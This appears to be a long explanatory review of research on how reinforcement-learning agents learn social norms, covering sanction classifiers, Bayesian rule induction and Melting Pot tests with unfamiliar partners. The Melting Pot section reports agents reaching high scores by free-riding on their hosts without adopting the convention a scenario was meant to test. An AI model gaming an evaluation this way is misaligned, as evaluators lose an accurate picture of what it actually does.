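Vinitsky and colleagues adapted their first game, Allelopathic Harvest, from *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020). The original game had 24 players and five colours of berry, while the adapted version has 16 players, three colours and 384 sites where berries grow. Eight of the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other eight get 2 for green and 1 for any other, so no agent prefers the third colour, blue. Agents can replant berries in a different colour. At each step, a site of a given colour produces a ripe berry with probability $0.0000025\,n$, where $n$ is the number of berries of that colour on the map, so berries of more common colours ripen faster.

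With 128 sites of each colour, about 123 berries ripen in 1,000 steps. If all 384 sites have the same colour, about 369 do, three times as many. If the agents share the berries equally and eat them all promptly, each agent gets roughly the following number of points per 1,000 steps:

| Field | Agent that prefers red | Agent that prefers green |
|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 10 | 10 |
| All red | 46 | 23 |
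| All green | 23 | 46 |
| All blue | 23 | 23 |

Any single colour is much better for everyone than the even mix. But the agents face a start-up problem because they disagree about which colour is best, and if some plant red while others plant green, they undo each other's work. They also face a free-rider problem, because planting takes time that an agent could spend eating. An agent that replants ten berries red in an evenly mixed field raises total growth by only 0.3%, and all 16 agents share the gain. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), which includes a version of the game, points out that agents can establish a single colour fairly quickly if everybody joins in, and then harvest faster for the rest of the episode.

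All agents start out grey. An agent that replants a berry takes on the colour it planted, and eating a berry may turn it grey again, so grey agents are generally the ones that eat without planting. The chance of turning grey is $1-m$, where $m$ is the share of the most common colour, so it shrinks as the field becomes uniform and there is less useful planting left to do. Vinitsky and colleagues made the chance depend on $m$ after seeing agents replant berries in quick succession, apparently to avoid being mistaken for free-riders.

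In the second game, Clean Up with Startup Problem, agents earn 1 point for each apple they eat. Apples grow only if agents remove pollution, which comes in two types, and growth depends on how unequal the amounts of the two types are. If the agents clean both types equally, no apples grow. They have to settle on one type to clean, though neither is better, and share the work. An agent that eats 21 apples in a row without cleaning turns grey.

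The games differ in how long the work lasts. Pollution comes back, so agents have to keep cleaning. A berry site keeps its colour until an agent replants it, so most of the effort in Allelopathic Harvest comes early.

### What the groups learned

Vinitsky and colleagues ran Allelopathic Harvest 20 times with the classifier and 20 times without it, using a different random seed each time. They ran Clean Up 10 times with the classifier and 10 times without it. The agents without a classifier could also zap, but they learned only from the game's own rewards.

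The classifiers quickly became good at predicting zaps, judged by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on zaps and on non-zaps. This is partly because the agents are rewarded for zapping where their classifiers predict a zap, so they make the predictions come true. But a classifier that Vinitsky and colleagues trained without letting it influence any agent also became accurate, which shows that the zaps had some regularity to begin with. They suggest a simple pattern, such as zapping agents that compete for the same berry or agents of a certain colour.

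In both games, groups with the classifier earned a higher collective return. This return excludes the pseudoreward but includes the losses from punishment, such as the time agents spend frozen, so the extra berries and apples more than made up for those losses. Vinitsky and colleagues show the size of the gain only as curves. In Clean Up, the groups came to favour one type of pollution over the other.

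In Allelopathic Harvest, the most common colour made up more than 50% of berries on average in the second half of an episode, compared with 33% in an even mix. But if one colour has half the sites and the other two have a quarter each, berries ripen only 12.5% faster than in an even mix, whereas in a field of one colour they ripen three times as fast. Results also varied widely between runs, and some fields became almost entirely one colour and stayed that way. Most of the change came in the first 100 million of about 500 million training steps, and one group later fell back into complete free-riding.

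Higher returns alone don't show that a norm is at work, so Vinitsky and colleagues also looked at whom the agents punished. For each colour of agent, they estimated the chance of a zap with Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{zap}\mid\text{colour})=\frac{P(\text{colour}\mid\text{zap})\,P(\text{zap})}{P(\text{colour})}.$$

As a made-up example, suppose grey agents are 30% of the agents in range and receive 50% of the zaps, while agents of the dominant colour are 50% of those in range and receive 20% of the zaps. A grey agent is then about four times as likely to be zapped as an agent of the dominant colour.

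Early in training in Allelopathic Harvest, the classifier clearly made free-riding riskier than planting the dominant colour. In Clean Up, the same pattern was noisier and appeared later. The difference was greater for agents that supported the second most common colour. Other agents zapped them much more often than they zapped supporters of the dominant colour. An agent that switched sides could therefore expect punishment even if it still did its share of the work. This is good evidence of a norm about how to cooperate, as well as a norm against free-riding.

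### How an accident becomes a norm

Vinitsky and colleagues call the process behind these results a "bandwagon" effect. At first the agents zap more or less at random, and by chance they zap agents of one colour slightly more often than the rest. The classifiers all train on the same public record, so they all pick up the same difference. Because the pseudoreward depends only on whether $p$ reaches 0.5, a slight difference can earn an agent the full $\alpha$. The agents then zap that colour more, which widens the difference in the record and makes the classifiers more certain. Agents of that colour learn to switch colour to avoid being zapped.

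This loop does not depend on which berries the agents prefer, and some groups settled on blue. All of these agents would do at least as well in a red field, and half of them would do twice as well, but no agent can switch the field to red alone. A single red site among 383 blue ones ripens 383 times more slowly than its neighbours, and the agent that planted it would probably get zapped for it. Planting blue is both a convention, which would partly persist without punishment because deviating alone is pointless, and a norm, because the others punish deviation.

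It is harder to explain why the groups usually ended up with useful norms, since a group could in principle learn from the same loop to punish everyone who plants. One plausible reason is that early zaps happen mostly in fights over ripe berries, and agents that eat a lot of berries tend to be grey, so free-riders would get more than their share of zaps from the start. Vinitsky and colleagues don't claim to have a complete explanation, and they accept that in some games the model might produce only harmful or very unfair norms. Nothing prevents a classifier from labelling all behaviour as approved or all of it as disapproved.

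The environment still helps by colouring agents according to what they have been doing, which makes planters and free-riders easy to tell apart, but it no longer indicates which behaviour is wrong. A classifier that sees one image at a time cannot learn a rule that depends on the order of events, such as a rule against jumping a queue, unless offenders carry a visible trace of what they did.

### Changing parts of the model

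Vinitsky and colleagues tested which parts of the model matter by changing three of them in Clean Up, with ten runs for each change.

In one test, each classifier learned only from sanctions that its own agent had observed. These groups did better than groups without a classifier but worse than groups with the full public record. Each classifier had fewer examples to learn from, which may have made its estimate of the norm noisier. The agents also no longer shared the same evidence, so their classifiers could disagree more, and the bandwagon depends on agreement. The result is still encouraging for using the model outside a simulation, where complete public records of who reproached whom are rare.

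Another test lowered both pseudorewards in Clean Up from their standard values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=2$ to 0.9. At the standard values, an agent that zaps an innocent rival to get one extra apple gains 1 point and loses 2. At 0.9, the same zap leaves it 0.1 ahead. Returns fell slightly but stayed above those of groups without a classifier, so the model still helps when agents can gain somewhat from misusing the beam. This test lowered both the penalty and the ratio of penalty to reward, so it can't show which of the two caused the drop in returns.

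In the standard model, the classifier stops learning early in training, while the rest of the agent continues to learn. The remaining change, in which Vinitsky and colleagues let the classifier keep learning, did the most damage. Collective return rose sharply early on and then quickly decayed.

The researchers offer two possible explanations but could not establish either. The groups soon stop free-riding, but agents still zap occasionally because they are exploring. With the free-riders gone, these stray zaps hit cooperative agents, and the classifier may learn from them to label cooperation as punishable. Alternatively, the network may forget how to recognise a violation it no longer sees (catastrophic forgetting), so free-riding can return unpunished.

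The loss function makes the stray zaps a serious problem because it gives zaps half the total weight, however few there are. The classifier learns from violations, but a successful norm makes these rare, so accidents come to make up most of that half. If the accidents hit everyone equally often, the best prediction for every agent moves towards 0.5, the threshold at which the pseudoreward changes sign. Small fluctuations would then determine whom agents are rewarded for punishing.

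Freezing the classifier avoids both problems. Vinitsky and colleagues chose when to freeze it by training without a freeze and noting when balanced accuracy passed 0.9. They settled on 50 million steps for Clean Up and 100 million for Allelopathic Harvest. The classifiers remained fairly accurate after the freeze, which indicates that the groups' norms did not drift much. But someone has to choose when to freeze the classifier, and whatever it has learned by then becomes permanent. This fits poorly with a stated advantage of the approach, that agents can keep learning throughout their lives with no separate training phase.

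### Taking a frozen classifier to another group

Freezing the classifier does no harm as long as an agent stays in the group it trained with. But if an agent from a group that plants red joins one that plants green, its classifier still predicts the old group's sanctions, which include punishment for planting green.

If none of the newcomer's weights change any more, it would presumably plant red and zap the locals for planting green. If its policy keeps updating, it can learn from the locals' zaps to stop planting red. Those zaps don't correct its punishing, because the pseudoreward comes from its own classifier. With $\alpha=0.2$, it still receives 0.2 for every zap at a green planter, so further training would tend to strengthen the mistake. The newcomer could end up planting green while punishing everyone else for doing so.

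The obvious remedy is to let the classifier learn again on arrival until it picks up the local norm, and then freeze it again. The newcomer would produce some of the evidence it needs, since the locals would zap it for planting red and those zaps would enter the record. Otherwise an orderly group offers little to learn from, because hardly anyone breaks the rules. Li and colleagues address this in NormGym by making sure that at least one established member breaks the norm while the newcomer is learning. Someone would also have to decide when to refreeze the classifier, and its accuracy on the new group's few zaps may be a poor guide.

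Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that self-driving cars could learn each city's customs from stored sanctions, but they did not test this. The suggestion is reasonable, since the classifier needs only a record of who punished whom and in what situation. However, every agent in their experiments learned alongside the same co-players from the first step, and so helped create the norm it learned. A car arriving in a new city would have to learn an existing norm, starting with a classifier trained on another city's customs. It would also have to distinguish honks of disapproval from warnings, whereas every zap in the games counts as a sanction by definition. Vinitsky and colleagues also worry that machines that learn norms from people may entrench people's existing biases.

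No published experiment appears to have trained CNM agents in one group and then moved them to another. Li and colleagues cite CNM as related work and describe NormGym as the first testbed in which a newcomer enters a community with a hidden norm. Their reinforcement-learning baseline is a standard algorithm with no sanction classifier. They train it from scratch for each norm, so it carries over nothing learned under the others.

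*Normative Modules* (2024) comes closest. It places a language-model agent as a newcomer in a scripted farming community, where members can harvest any of five crops and criticise one another's choices. The newcomer is told only to be a good citizen, and has to learn which institution's guidance the community follows. In one version, the locals ignore the only institution and criticise anyone who obeys it. The newcomer learns from sanctions in an established group, but it arrives with no trained habit of punishing to unlearn. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) develops a rival approach, which replaces the classifier with explicit candidate rules whose probabilities the agent updates as it watches others.

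## How do newcomers learn a group's rules when they assume that shared rules exist?

The CNM learns from records of who punished whom. A newcomer can also learn from what people refrain from doing, even if nobody punishes anyone. If everybody walks past a tree full of ripe apples, there is probably a rule against picking them, whereas a single person who does so may just dislike apples. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan built agents that make this kind of inference.

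The agents assume "shared normativity", meaning that everyone in the group follows one common set of rules while pursuing their own interests. A newcomer doesn't know what the rules are, only that there may be some. This assumption makes learning much faster because every member's behavior is evidence about the same rules, whereas the newcomer has to learn each member's tastes separately.

People seem to make similar inferences. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) reports an online experiment in which 200 Americans read about a diner who leaves his tray on the table and a pedestrian who drops a piece of paper. On average, participants thought the relevant norm was less likely to exist after reading about the violation, and more likely again if a bystander then objected. Participants also thought that a norm changes what people want. In Oldenburg and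 Zhi-Xuan's model, however, an agent's desires stay fixed and rules only add a reason to act against them.

### Adding rules to a game

A norm-augmented Markov game is an ordinary Markov game plus a set of possible norms, each agent's beliefs about them, and a loss for breaking them. A norm $\nu$ is a function that takes an agent's history of states and actions and returns 0 if the agent complied and 1 if it broke the norm. Each agent starts with a prior probability that all agents will comply with $\nu$ at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of the time, so an occasional violation doesn't disprove a norm. The agent then tries to maximise

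$$R'_i = R_i(s,a_i,s')-\sum_{N}P_i(N\mid h)\sum_{\nu\in N}C_i(\nu)\,\nu(h).$$

$R_i$ is the agent's ordinary reward, $P_i(N\mid h)$ is the probability it assigns to the set of norms $N$ after the history $h$, and $C_i(\nu)$ is what it loses by breaking the norm $\nu$. For example, if $C_i(\nu) = 1$ for a ban $\nu$ and the agent is 60% sure the ban exists, it expects to lose 0.6 by breaking it.

The designers build this loss into the agent, and no other agent imposes it. Without it, an agent could learn all the rules and then ignore them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call the rules norms, although no sanctions back the rules in their experiments. They argue that learning what the rules are can be studied separately from acquiring the motivation to follow them, since designers can often simply build that motivation into a machine.

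The rules are either prohibitions or obligations. A prohibition forbids an action with a certain result, such as moving onto a square that holds an apple and belongs to someone else. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For instance, when the river is more than 30% polluted, agents in the cleaner role must clean it within 20 steps.

### From an observed act to a belief

The learner starts with 68 candidate rules, each with a probability of 0.05. The rules combine things it can observe, such as the number of apples nearby, who owns a piece of land, how dirty the river is and which role an agent has.

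For each candidate, the learner works out how valuable every available action would be to another agent if that rule were the only one in force. It then assumes that agents usually, but not always, choose the more valuable action:

$$\pi(a\mid h,s,\nu)=\frac{\exp Q^{\nu}(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\exp Q^{\nu}(s,a')}.$$

$Q^{\nu}(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$ under rule $\nu$, including later rewards. The calculation also assumes that the other agents know the rules with certainty. When the learner sees what an agent actually does, it updates the rule's probability with Bayes' rule:

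$$P^{t+1}(\nu)\propto \pi(a\mid h,s,\nu)\,P^{t}(\nu).$$

Strictly speaking, the learner should compare whole sets of rules, but 68 candidate rules can form about $3\times10^{20}$ sets. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan therefore update the learner's belief in each rule separately, as if the other rules didn't exist.

This example of one update uses invented numbers, except for the apple's value, the violation cost and the prior, which come from the paper. An agent stands next to an apple on a neighbour's land and can either take it or walk past. Taking it is worth 1 and walking past is worth 0. If taking neighbours' apples is banned, breaking the ban costs 1. The example ignores everything that happens later.

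| | No rule | Ban on neighbours' apples |
|---|---|---|
| Value of taking the apple | 1 | 0 |
| Value of walking past | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of taking the apple | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Chance of walking past | 0.27 | 0.50 |

The agent walks past. The probability of a ban rises from 0.05 to

$$\frac{0.05\times0.50}{0.05\times0.50+0.95\times0.27}\approx0.09.$$

One apple left on the tree is weak evidence, but ten in a row raise the probability to 0.96. If the agent had taken the apple, the probability would have dropped to about 0.035.

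In this example, the ban only cancels out the apple's value, so the learner expects even agents who know the rule to take the apple half the time. A violation is therefore weaker evidence against the ban than compliance is for it, and in the long run the learner becomes sure of the ban as long as agents walk past more than 38% of the apples. If the learner assumed a violation cost of 5 instead, one violation would cancel out nearly three observations of compliance.

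The learner also has to decide which rules to follow while it is still unsure of them. Under "thresholding", it follows every rule whose probability is at least 0.95. Under "sampling", it picks a random set of rules according to their probabilities, follows them for 10 or 15 steps, then picks again. When planning, it counts violations of prohibitions as losses. When an obligation comes into force, it stops collecting rewards and plans how to fulfil the obligation.

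### Learning by watching

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested this in a world they built from several Melting Pot games. Agents gain 1 point for each apple they eat and lose 0.01 points for each action. Apples grow back faster near other apples and more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Each agent has its own territory and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". They ran each condition 13 times.

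In the main experiment, one newcomer joined three experienced agents for 300 steps. The experienced agents were certain of five rules, including a ban on picking apples where few others grow and a duty for farmers to pay the cleaner in apples. The newcomer used thresholding. The table gives its recall (the share of the group's rules it accepted) and its precision (the share of its accepted rules that the group had).

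| Step | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 |

By the end, the newcomer had found about four of the five rules, but these averages imply that it had also accepted roughly nine rules the group didn't have. When the group had only one rule, precision was 0.06.

Some of the extra rules are harmless because they overlap with real ones. If agents must clean the river when it is 30% polluted, they must also clean it when it is 40% polluted, and a learner that updates each rule separately accepts both. Other extra rules are mistakes. The cleaners kept the river from getting more than 55% polluted, which looked to the newcomers as if the agents were avoiding a forbidden situation. The newcomers often concluded that nobody may move when the river is that dirty.

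The newcomer made the opposite mistake about the farmer's duty to pay. After 300 steps, its average belief in this rule was only 0.4. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay it and often failed, so the newcomer tended to conclude that there was no such duty.

A newcomer that accepts too many rules loses some freedom of movement, but it would be worse if it also punished others for breaking them. The 68 candidates include a duty to sanction anyone who breaks a norm, although none of the experiments tested it. An agent that learned this duty would punish according to the rules it currently believed in, so its targets would change as it learned a new group's rules, which is an advantage over a frozen classifier. But with two in three of its beliefs wrong, it would punish many innocent agents.

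With all five rules in force, agents collected more total reward and few apple fields dried out, whereas the fields dried out quickly without the rules. The duty to clean the river seems to have helped a lot. The ban on picking apples where few grow had little effect, perhaps because the apples it saved only made up for the ones agents left uneaten.

### How much less experience is it?

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast their 300 steps with the "millions of steps" needed by model-free learners, which adjust their habits by trial and error without planning ahead. They cite *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, whose standard runs lasted 10 million steps, about 33,000 times as long. The CNM's classifiers trained for at least 50 million steps before they were frozen.

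The gap is real, but the agents face different tasks and start with different information. The model-free agents start with random networks and pixel input, so they spend much of their training learning to move and eat. They also have to create a convention, whereas the Bayesian newcomer joins a group that already has one. The newcomer can see the whole environment and starts with a model of how it works, a rough idea of the other agents' goals, and a short list of candidate rules that includes the right ones. Its planning also takes more computing time per step, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out. The experiment shows that an agent with this knowledge can learn rules quickly, but not how much of the gap comes from assuming that the rules are shared, since no condition removed only that assumption.

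### When experienced agents die

Groups lose members and gain new ones, so their rules last only if newcomers learn them in time. To test this, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan simulated groups of six agents, two in each role, with staggered ages. Three agents knew the rules at the start. When an agent died, a "child" with the same role replaced it and started over with a probability of 0.05 for every rule. The agents used sampling and drew a new sample every 10 steps.

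The ban on picking apples where few grow persisted even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Everyone had to follow it, so a new agent had five others to learn from.

Obligations did much worse. The groups eventually forgot all of them, and even a lifespan of 600 steps didn't reliably prevent this, although a newcomer in the earlier experiment had learned most of them within 300. A newborn cleaner has only one other agent from which to learn a cleaner's duties. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that sampling made the problem worse, because an agent gives up on a duty halfway if the next draw leaves it out. If an agent is 80% sure of a duty that takes 30 steps, or three draws, all three will include the duty only about half the time ($0.8^3\approx0.51$). Each time the agent gives up, the others see it ignoring the duty and become less sure that the duty exists.

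Unlike the CNM, the Bayesian learner does well in an orderly group, but it has trouble with rules that apply rarely or only to a few people.

### A group that starts without rules

In the last experiment, three agents, one in each role, started with a probability of 0.05 for every rule. They used sampling, with a new draw every 15 steps, so each agent occasionally tried a rule that it considered unlikely. The others assumed, wrongly at first, that everybody else knew the rules, so they took this as evidence that the rule existed. They became more likely to follow it themselves, which confirmed it for the first agent. Agents can therefore come to share rules by acting as if shared rules already existed.

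To show that agents came to agree, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan compare two averages of their beliefs. If two agents believe a rule with probability 0.95 and the third with 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.65, but the geometric mean is only 0.36. The geometric mean gets close to 1 only when all three believe the rule. In the experiment, the ordinary average rose gradually, and then the geometric mean rose sharply. However, these curves include only rules that agents ended up believing, so they don't show how often groups reach agreement.

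The three most common rules each emerged in 8 of the 13 runs. The paper prints this as "0.61%", which must mean a share of 0.61, since a single run is already 7.7%. One of the three is useful because it requires egalitarians to clean the river when it is more than 30% polluted. The other two forbid moving when the river is very dirty. Another rule, which emerged in 6 runs, forbids moving while facing east.

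Many of the rules were therefore silly, as they can be in CNM groups. Agents are worse off when they break a rule they believe in, even if it does no good, so bad rules can persist. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan expect better rules to emerge if agents choose more strategically which ones to follow.

### When the assumption is wrong

In all of these experiments, the right rules were on the list, and no agent arrived with confident beliefs from another group. We have to use the update rule to work out what happens when either condition fails. The figures below use the invented apple example, so they illustrate the direction of the effect but give little indication of its size.

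If the true rule is not on the newcomer's list of possible rules, it has a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise that probability. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* makes the same point about Bayesian decision theory in general and uses it to argue for learning by habit in large worlds.

The learner may not notice that something is missing. Suppose the group forbids taking neighbours' apples only on odd-numbered steps, and its members take every apple they may. They walk past half the apples, which is exactly what the learner expects under a complete ban. After about 50 observations, it would be confident that all neighbours' apples are forbidden. It would never break the group's rule, but it would also pass up every neighbour's apple it was allowed to take.

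A longer list of candidate rules would help, if the computation is feasible. Stephen Cranefield and Ashish Dhiman identify norms by sampling, which allows a program to explore a large set of hypotheses without checking each one (their code is public as *MCMC norm learning*). Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that language models could supply the prior probabilities. That might cover far more of the rules people actually have, though a language model may do no better than a fixed list on a recently invented rule.

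**The group is split.** Suppose half the members never take neighbours' apples, while the other half have no such rule and walk past 27% of them. Overall, members walk past 63%, well above the 38% needed for the newcomer to become sure of a ban, so it would learn a rule that half the group doesn't have. If the second half has a different rule that is compatible with the first, the newcomer could accept both and be stricter than anyone in the group.

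If the rules are instead incompatible, with half the group queuing on the left and half on the right, each rule fails to predict half of what the newcomer sees, and the newcomer's belief in both declines. With a violation cost of 1, it would adopt the more common rule only if more than about 62% of the members followed it. It would then follow that rule with everyone, including the people who queue on the other side. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* studies a related problem in bargaining and finds that agents have trouble reaching agreement if they stick to one principle of fairness, and do better if they can switch between principles.

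The method can handle rules that differ by visible role, because many of the candidate obligations apply only to agents that look like cleaners, farmers or egalitarians. It cannot represent two factions that look the same but follow different rules. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) lists detecting such sub-communities among its research questions on norm identification.

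The experienced agents in the main experiment assigned their rules a probability of exactly 1. Bayesian updating can't lower a probability of 1, so if one of these agents moved to another group, it would keep following its old rules no matter how often it saw the new group break them.

Less extreme beliefs can change, but slowly. Suppose an agent has seen members of its old group walk past 100 apples in a row. If it joined a group without the ban, it would have to watch about 500 more choices before its belief in the ban fell below 0.95. Meanwhile it could learn the new group's rules at normal speed, so it would follow both groups' rules for a long time. In the 2019 experiment, many human participants were also certain that the tray or littering norm existed before they had seen anyone act.

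An agent could instead reset its beliefs to 0.05, the value a newborn starts with, when it joins a new group. But then it would also forget useful rules, such as a taboo on poisonous food, and it would need to know that it had entered a different group.

Some of the beliefs an agent brings to a new group were never true in any group. The newcomers who concluded that nobody is allowed to move when the river is more than 55% polluted were not harmed by this belief in their original group, because the river never got that dirty. In a group that neglects its river, such an agent would probably stand still when the river needed cleaning.

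## What do Melting Pot and similar tests show about cooperation with strangers?

An agent's bad habits and mistaken beliefs may do it no harm until its partners change. Testing it with new partners can expose these flaws, but designing new social situations by hand is slow. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* automates most of this work with learning agents. Adding new co-players to a familiar map creates a new test, and researchers at DeepMind and Google trained co-players for about 85 of these tests, keeping them apart from the agents under test until evaluation. The tests score agents by the reward they collect, not by whether they follow anyone's rules.

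### Free training, unseen partners

Each test scenario in Melting Pot combines a substrate, which is the physical environment (the map, the objects and the rules of movement), with a background population of held-out co-players. Researchers may train their agents on the substrate for as long as they like and by any method, even showing agents their co-players' rewards, but they may not train on the scenario.

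During a test, the agents' weights no longer change. An agent can still adapt because its network has a memory of the episode so far, but it usually has only 1,000 or 2,000 steps to learn what its partners are like.

Melting Pot creates the strangers by training bots with rewards that the tested agents never receive. In one game, two players must guard a room of apples together, each at its own entrance. No agents were known that could learn to trust a partner in this way, so Melting Pot penalised its bots for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. Each bot then stayed in its own half and guarded its own door, just as a trustworthy partner would. For more complicated bots, a short script switches between several simple trained behaviours. One such bot cleans a river only while others are cleaning it.

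### What the score averages

The main score is the focal per-capita return, the average reward of the agents under test:

$$\bar R(f\mid\mathcal M,\mathbf c,g)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i\,\mathbb E\big[R_i\big].$$

Here $\mathcal M$ is the substrate, $f$ is the focal population and $g$ is the background population. $R_i$ is player $i$'s total reward in an episode, and $c_i$ is 1 if a focal agent fills position $i$ and 0 if a background agent does. There are $N$ players, of whom $m$ are focal. The expectation is over the random draw of agents and over chance events in the game.

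Suppose that in one episode with four players, the two focal agents earn 10 and 4 and the two background agents earn 12 each. The focal per-capita return is

$$\tfrac12(1\cdot10+1\cdot4+0\cdot12+0\cdot12)=7.$$

The hosts' rewards have no effect on it, and two focal agents that earned 7 each would get the same score.

The protocol draws each focal agent independently, so a population cannot rely on a fixed division of labour. In the river-cleaning game Clean Up, for example, seven agents train together, and one of them might learn to do all the cleaning. If a scenario has four focal players, the chance that none of them is the cleaner is $(6/7)^4$, or 54%.

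Rewards differ greatly between games, so Melting Pot rescales them. In each scenario, the worst agent scores 0 and the best scores 1. The comparison includes an agent that acts at random and an "exploiter", which trains directly on the test scenario to estimate how much reward is available.

### Majority or minority

Melting Pot tests agents both as the majority and as the minority, because a car manufacturer, for example, doesn't know whether its self-driving cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. In resident mode, the focal agents outnumber the strangers, which tests whether they can maintain their way of cooperating when a few strangers are present. In visitor mode, the strangers are the majority. Some scenarios have equal numbers of both.

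Visitor mode is more useful for studying norms. A few visitors can rarely change what the majority does, so they have to notice the local custom and adjust to it. Because their weights are frozen, any adjustment must come from what they have observed in that episode. But an agent can also do well without noticing the custom, if the habits it learned in training happen to suit the hosts.

Universalization mode involves no strangers, because the test picks one agent and fills every position with copies of it. This shows what happens when everyone behaves like that agent, and it reveals which agents are specialists. In a game about keeping two chemical cycles running, agents trained with the OPRE algorithm scored 237.9 each with their training partners but only 1.5 when all the players were copies of one agent.

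### Visiting groups with settled habits

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* reports results for three learning algorithms: A3C, a standard method; V-MPO, a newer one; and OPRE, a method designed for multiplayer games. Each agent trained for a billion steps.

In the berry-planting game Allelopathic Harvest, berries ripen fastest when the whole field is one colour. One scenario places four visiting agents that prefer red berries among twelve that persistently plant green. The designers say the visitors should switch to planting green. In another scenario, a single agent that plants green visits fifteen focal agents that prefer red, and the designers expect the focal agents to punish it with their beam.

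| Allelopathic Harvest | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With training partners | 63.8 | 61.4 | 33.1 | – |
| Visiting twelve green-planters | 137.5 | 140.3 | 125.5 | 161.2 |
| Visited by one green-planter | 42.6 | 36.4 | 60.7 | 66.8 |

The visitors earned at least twice as much among strangers as with their training partners, most likely because they ate while their hosts planted, rather than because they learned to plant green. This version has 348 berry sites, and each site ripens at each step with a probability of 0.000005 times the number of sites of its colour. Even an entirely green field would produce at most about 1,200 ripe berries in an episode of 2,000 steps, or 76 for each of the sixteen players. Green berries are worth 1 point, so if the field was mostly green, the visitors ate far more than an equal share. The scenario is supposed to test whether agents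 follow the local convention, but agents could get a high score by free-riding on it.

The scores also don't clearly show whether the residents punished the lone green-planter. When it visited, A3C agents earned a third less than their usual return, while V-MPO agents earned nearly double theirs. V-MPO agents may have driven it off, or they may have planted so little themselves that the visitor's planting raised their return.

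Clean Up has the same problem. Apples stop growing if the river gets too dirty, and agents trained with any of the three algorithms to maximise their own reward earned 0.0 with their training partners because they hardly cleaned. In one scenario, three of these agents visit four hosts that alternate between 250 steps of cleaning and 250 steps of eating. The best response for the group is to clean while the hosts eat. OPRE agents earned 181.3 each, almost the same as V-MPO agents trained to maximise the group's reward (185.1), which did clean when they played among themselves. The OPRE agents presumably just ate the apples that the hosts' cleaning produced.

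In another Clean Up scenario, the four hosts clean the river nearly all the time and rarely eat. The designers consider eating without cleaning the right choice, because more cleaning would be wasted effort. Whether a visitor should clean therefore depends on what the hosts do, and a population that always cleans can lose points for it.

Agents cannot free-ride in the two coordination games. Eight players collect coloured items, and when one player fires its beam at another, both are rewarded according to how well their collections match. In Pure Coordination, all three colours are worth the same. A3C agents earned 4.4 with their training partners. When a single A3C agent joined seven hosts that all collected the same colour, it earned 2.7, 1.1 or 1.6, depending on the colour, while exploiters earned 3.2 to 3.7.

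In Rationalizable Coordination, players who match get 1, 2 or 3 points, depending on the colour. Agents that train together have good reason to settle on the best colour, but a visitor should use the hosts' colour even if it is a worse one.

| Colour the hosts collect | A3C | V-MPO | Exploiter | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 1 point | 3.1 | 2.0 | 7.7 | 0.3 |
| Worth 2 points | 1.3 | 0.9 | 6.4 | 0.2 |
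| Worth 3 points | 6.0 | 5.6 | 8.7 | 0.4 |

The A3C agents earned 69% of the exploiter's return when the hosts collected the best colour, 40% when they collected the worst and 20% when they collected the middle one. The agents probably had a habit of collecting the best colour and struggled to change it. These scenarios are the suite's clearest test of whether agents adapt to an unfamiliar convention, and the baseline agents did badly on them.

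The colour-collecting tests involve conventions rather than norms, because a visitor that collects the wrong colour earns no reward whether or not anyone disapproves. The hosts that come closest to punishing anyone are the "grim reciprocators" in a game based on the Prisoner's Dilemma. They cooperate until a partner has defected against them twice, then defect against everyone they meet for the rest of the episode, including players who did nothing wrong. The designers suggest that a visitor should cooperate until shortly before the episode ends.

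A3C agents earned 52.3 as visitors to these hosts, 86% of the exploiter's return. They had earned only 7.1 with their training partners, compared with 20.0 for agents trained to maximise the group's reward, which suggests that the A3C agents mostly cheated. Hosts that retaliated after a single offence reduced the A3C agents' return to 32.9, but this was still 89% of what an exploiter could earn from those hosts.

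### Why training for the group often backfired

For most games, the designers also trained a "prosocial" version of each algorithm, in which the players share all rewards equally. Overall, these agents scored lower in the test scenarios with strangers than agents trained to maximise their own reward.

In Commons Harvest: Open, sixteen players eat apples that regrow only if others are left nearby. A patch that the players have picked bare never recovers. The scenarios add strangers that overharvest and often fire their beams at others. These are the returns of V-MPO agents:

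| Commons Harvest: Open | Trained for own reward | Trained for group reward |
|---|---|---|
| With training partners | 16.3 | 65.7 |
| Two of sixteen players are strangers | 16.2 | 24.5 |
| Six of sixteen players are strangers | 15.9 | 13.4 |

The prosocial agents had learned to leave enough apples to regrow, which made them four times as productive among themselves. With two strangers present, they lost more than 60% of this return, and with six they did worse than the selfish agents. The selfish agents had little return to lose because they already overharvested.

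*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* explains that prosocial agents meet only cooperative partners in training, so they never learn to deal with uncooperative ones. In Commons Harvest, residents should fire at strangers who get too close to a patch of apples, but they get no practice at this if nobody in their training group overharvests. Shared rewards also make learning harder in general, because an agent is rewarded for what others do and may learn to do nothing.

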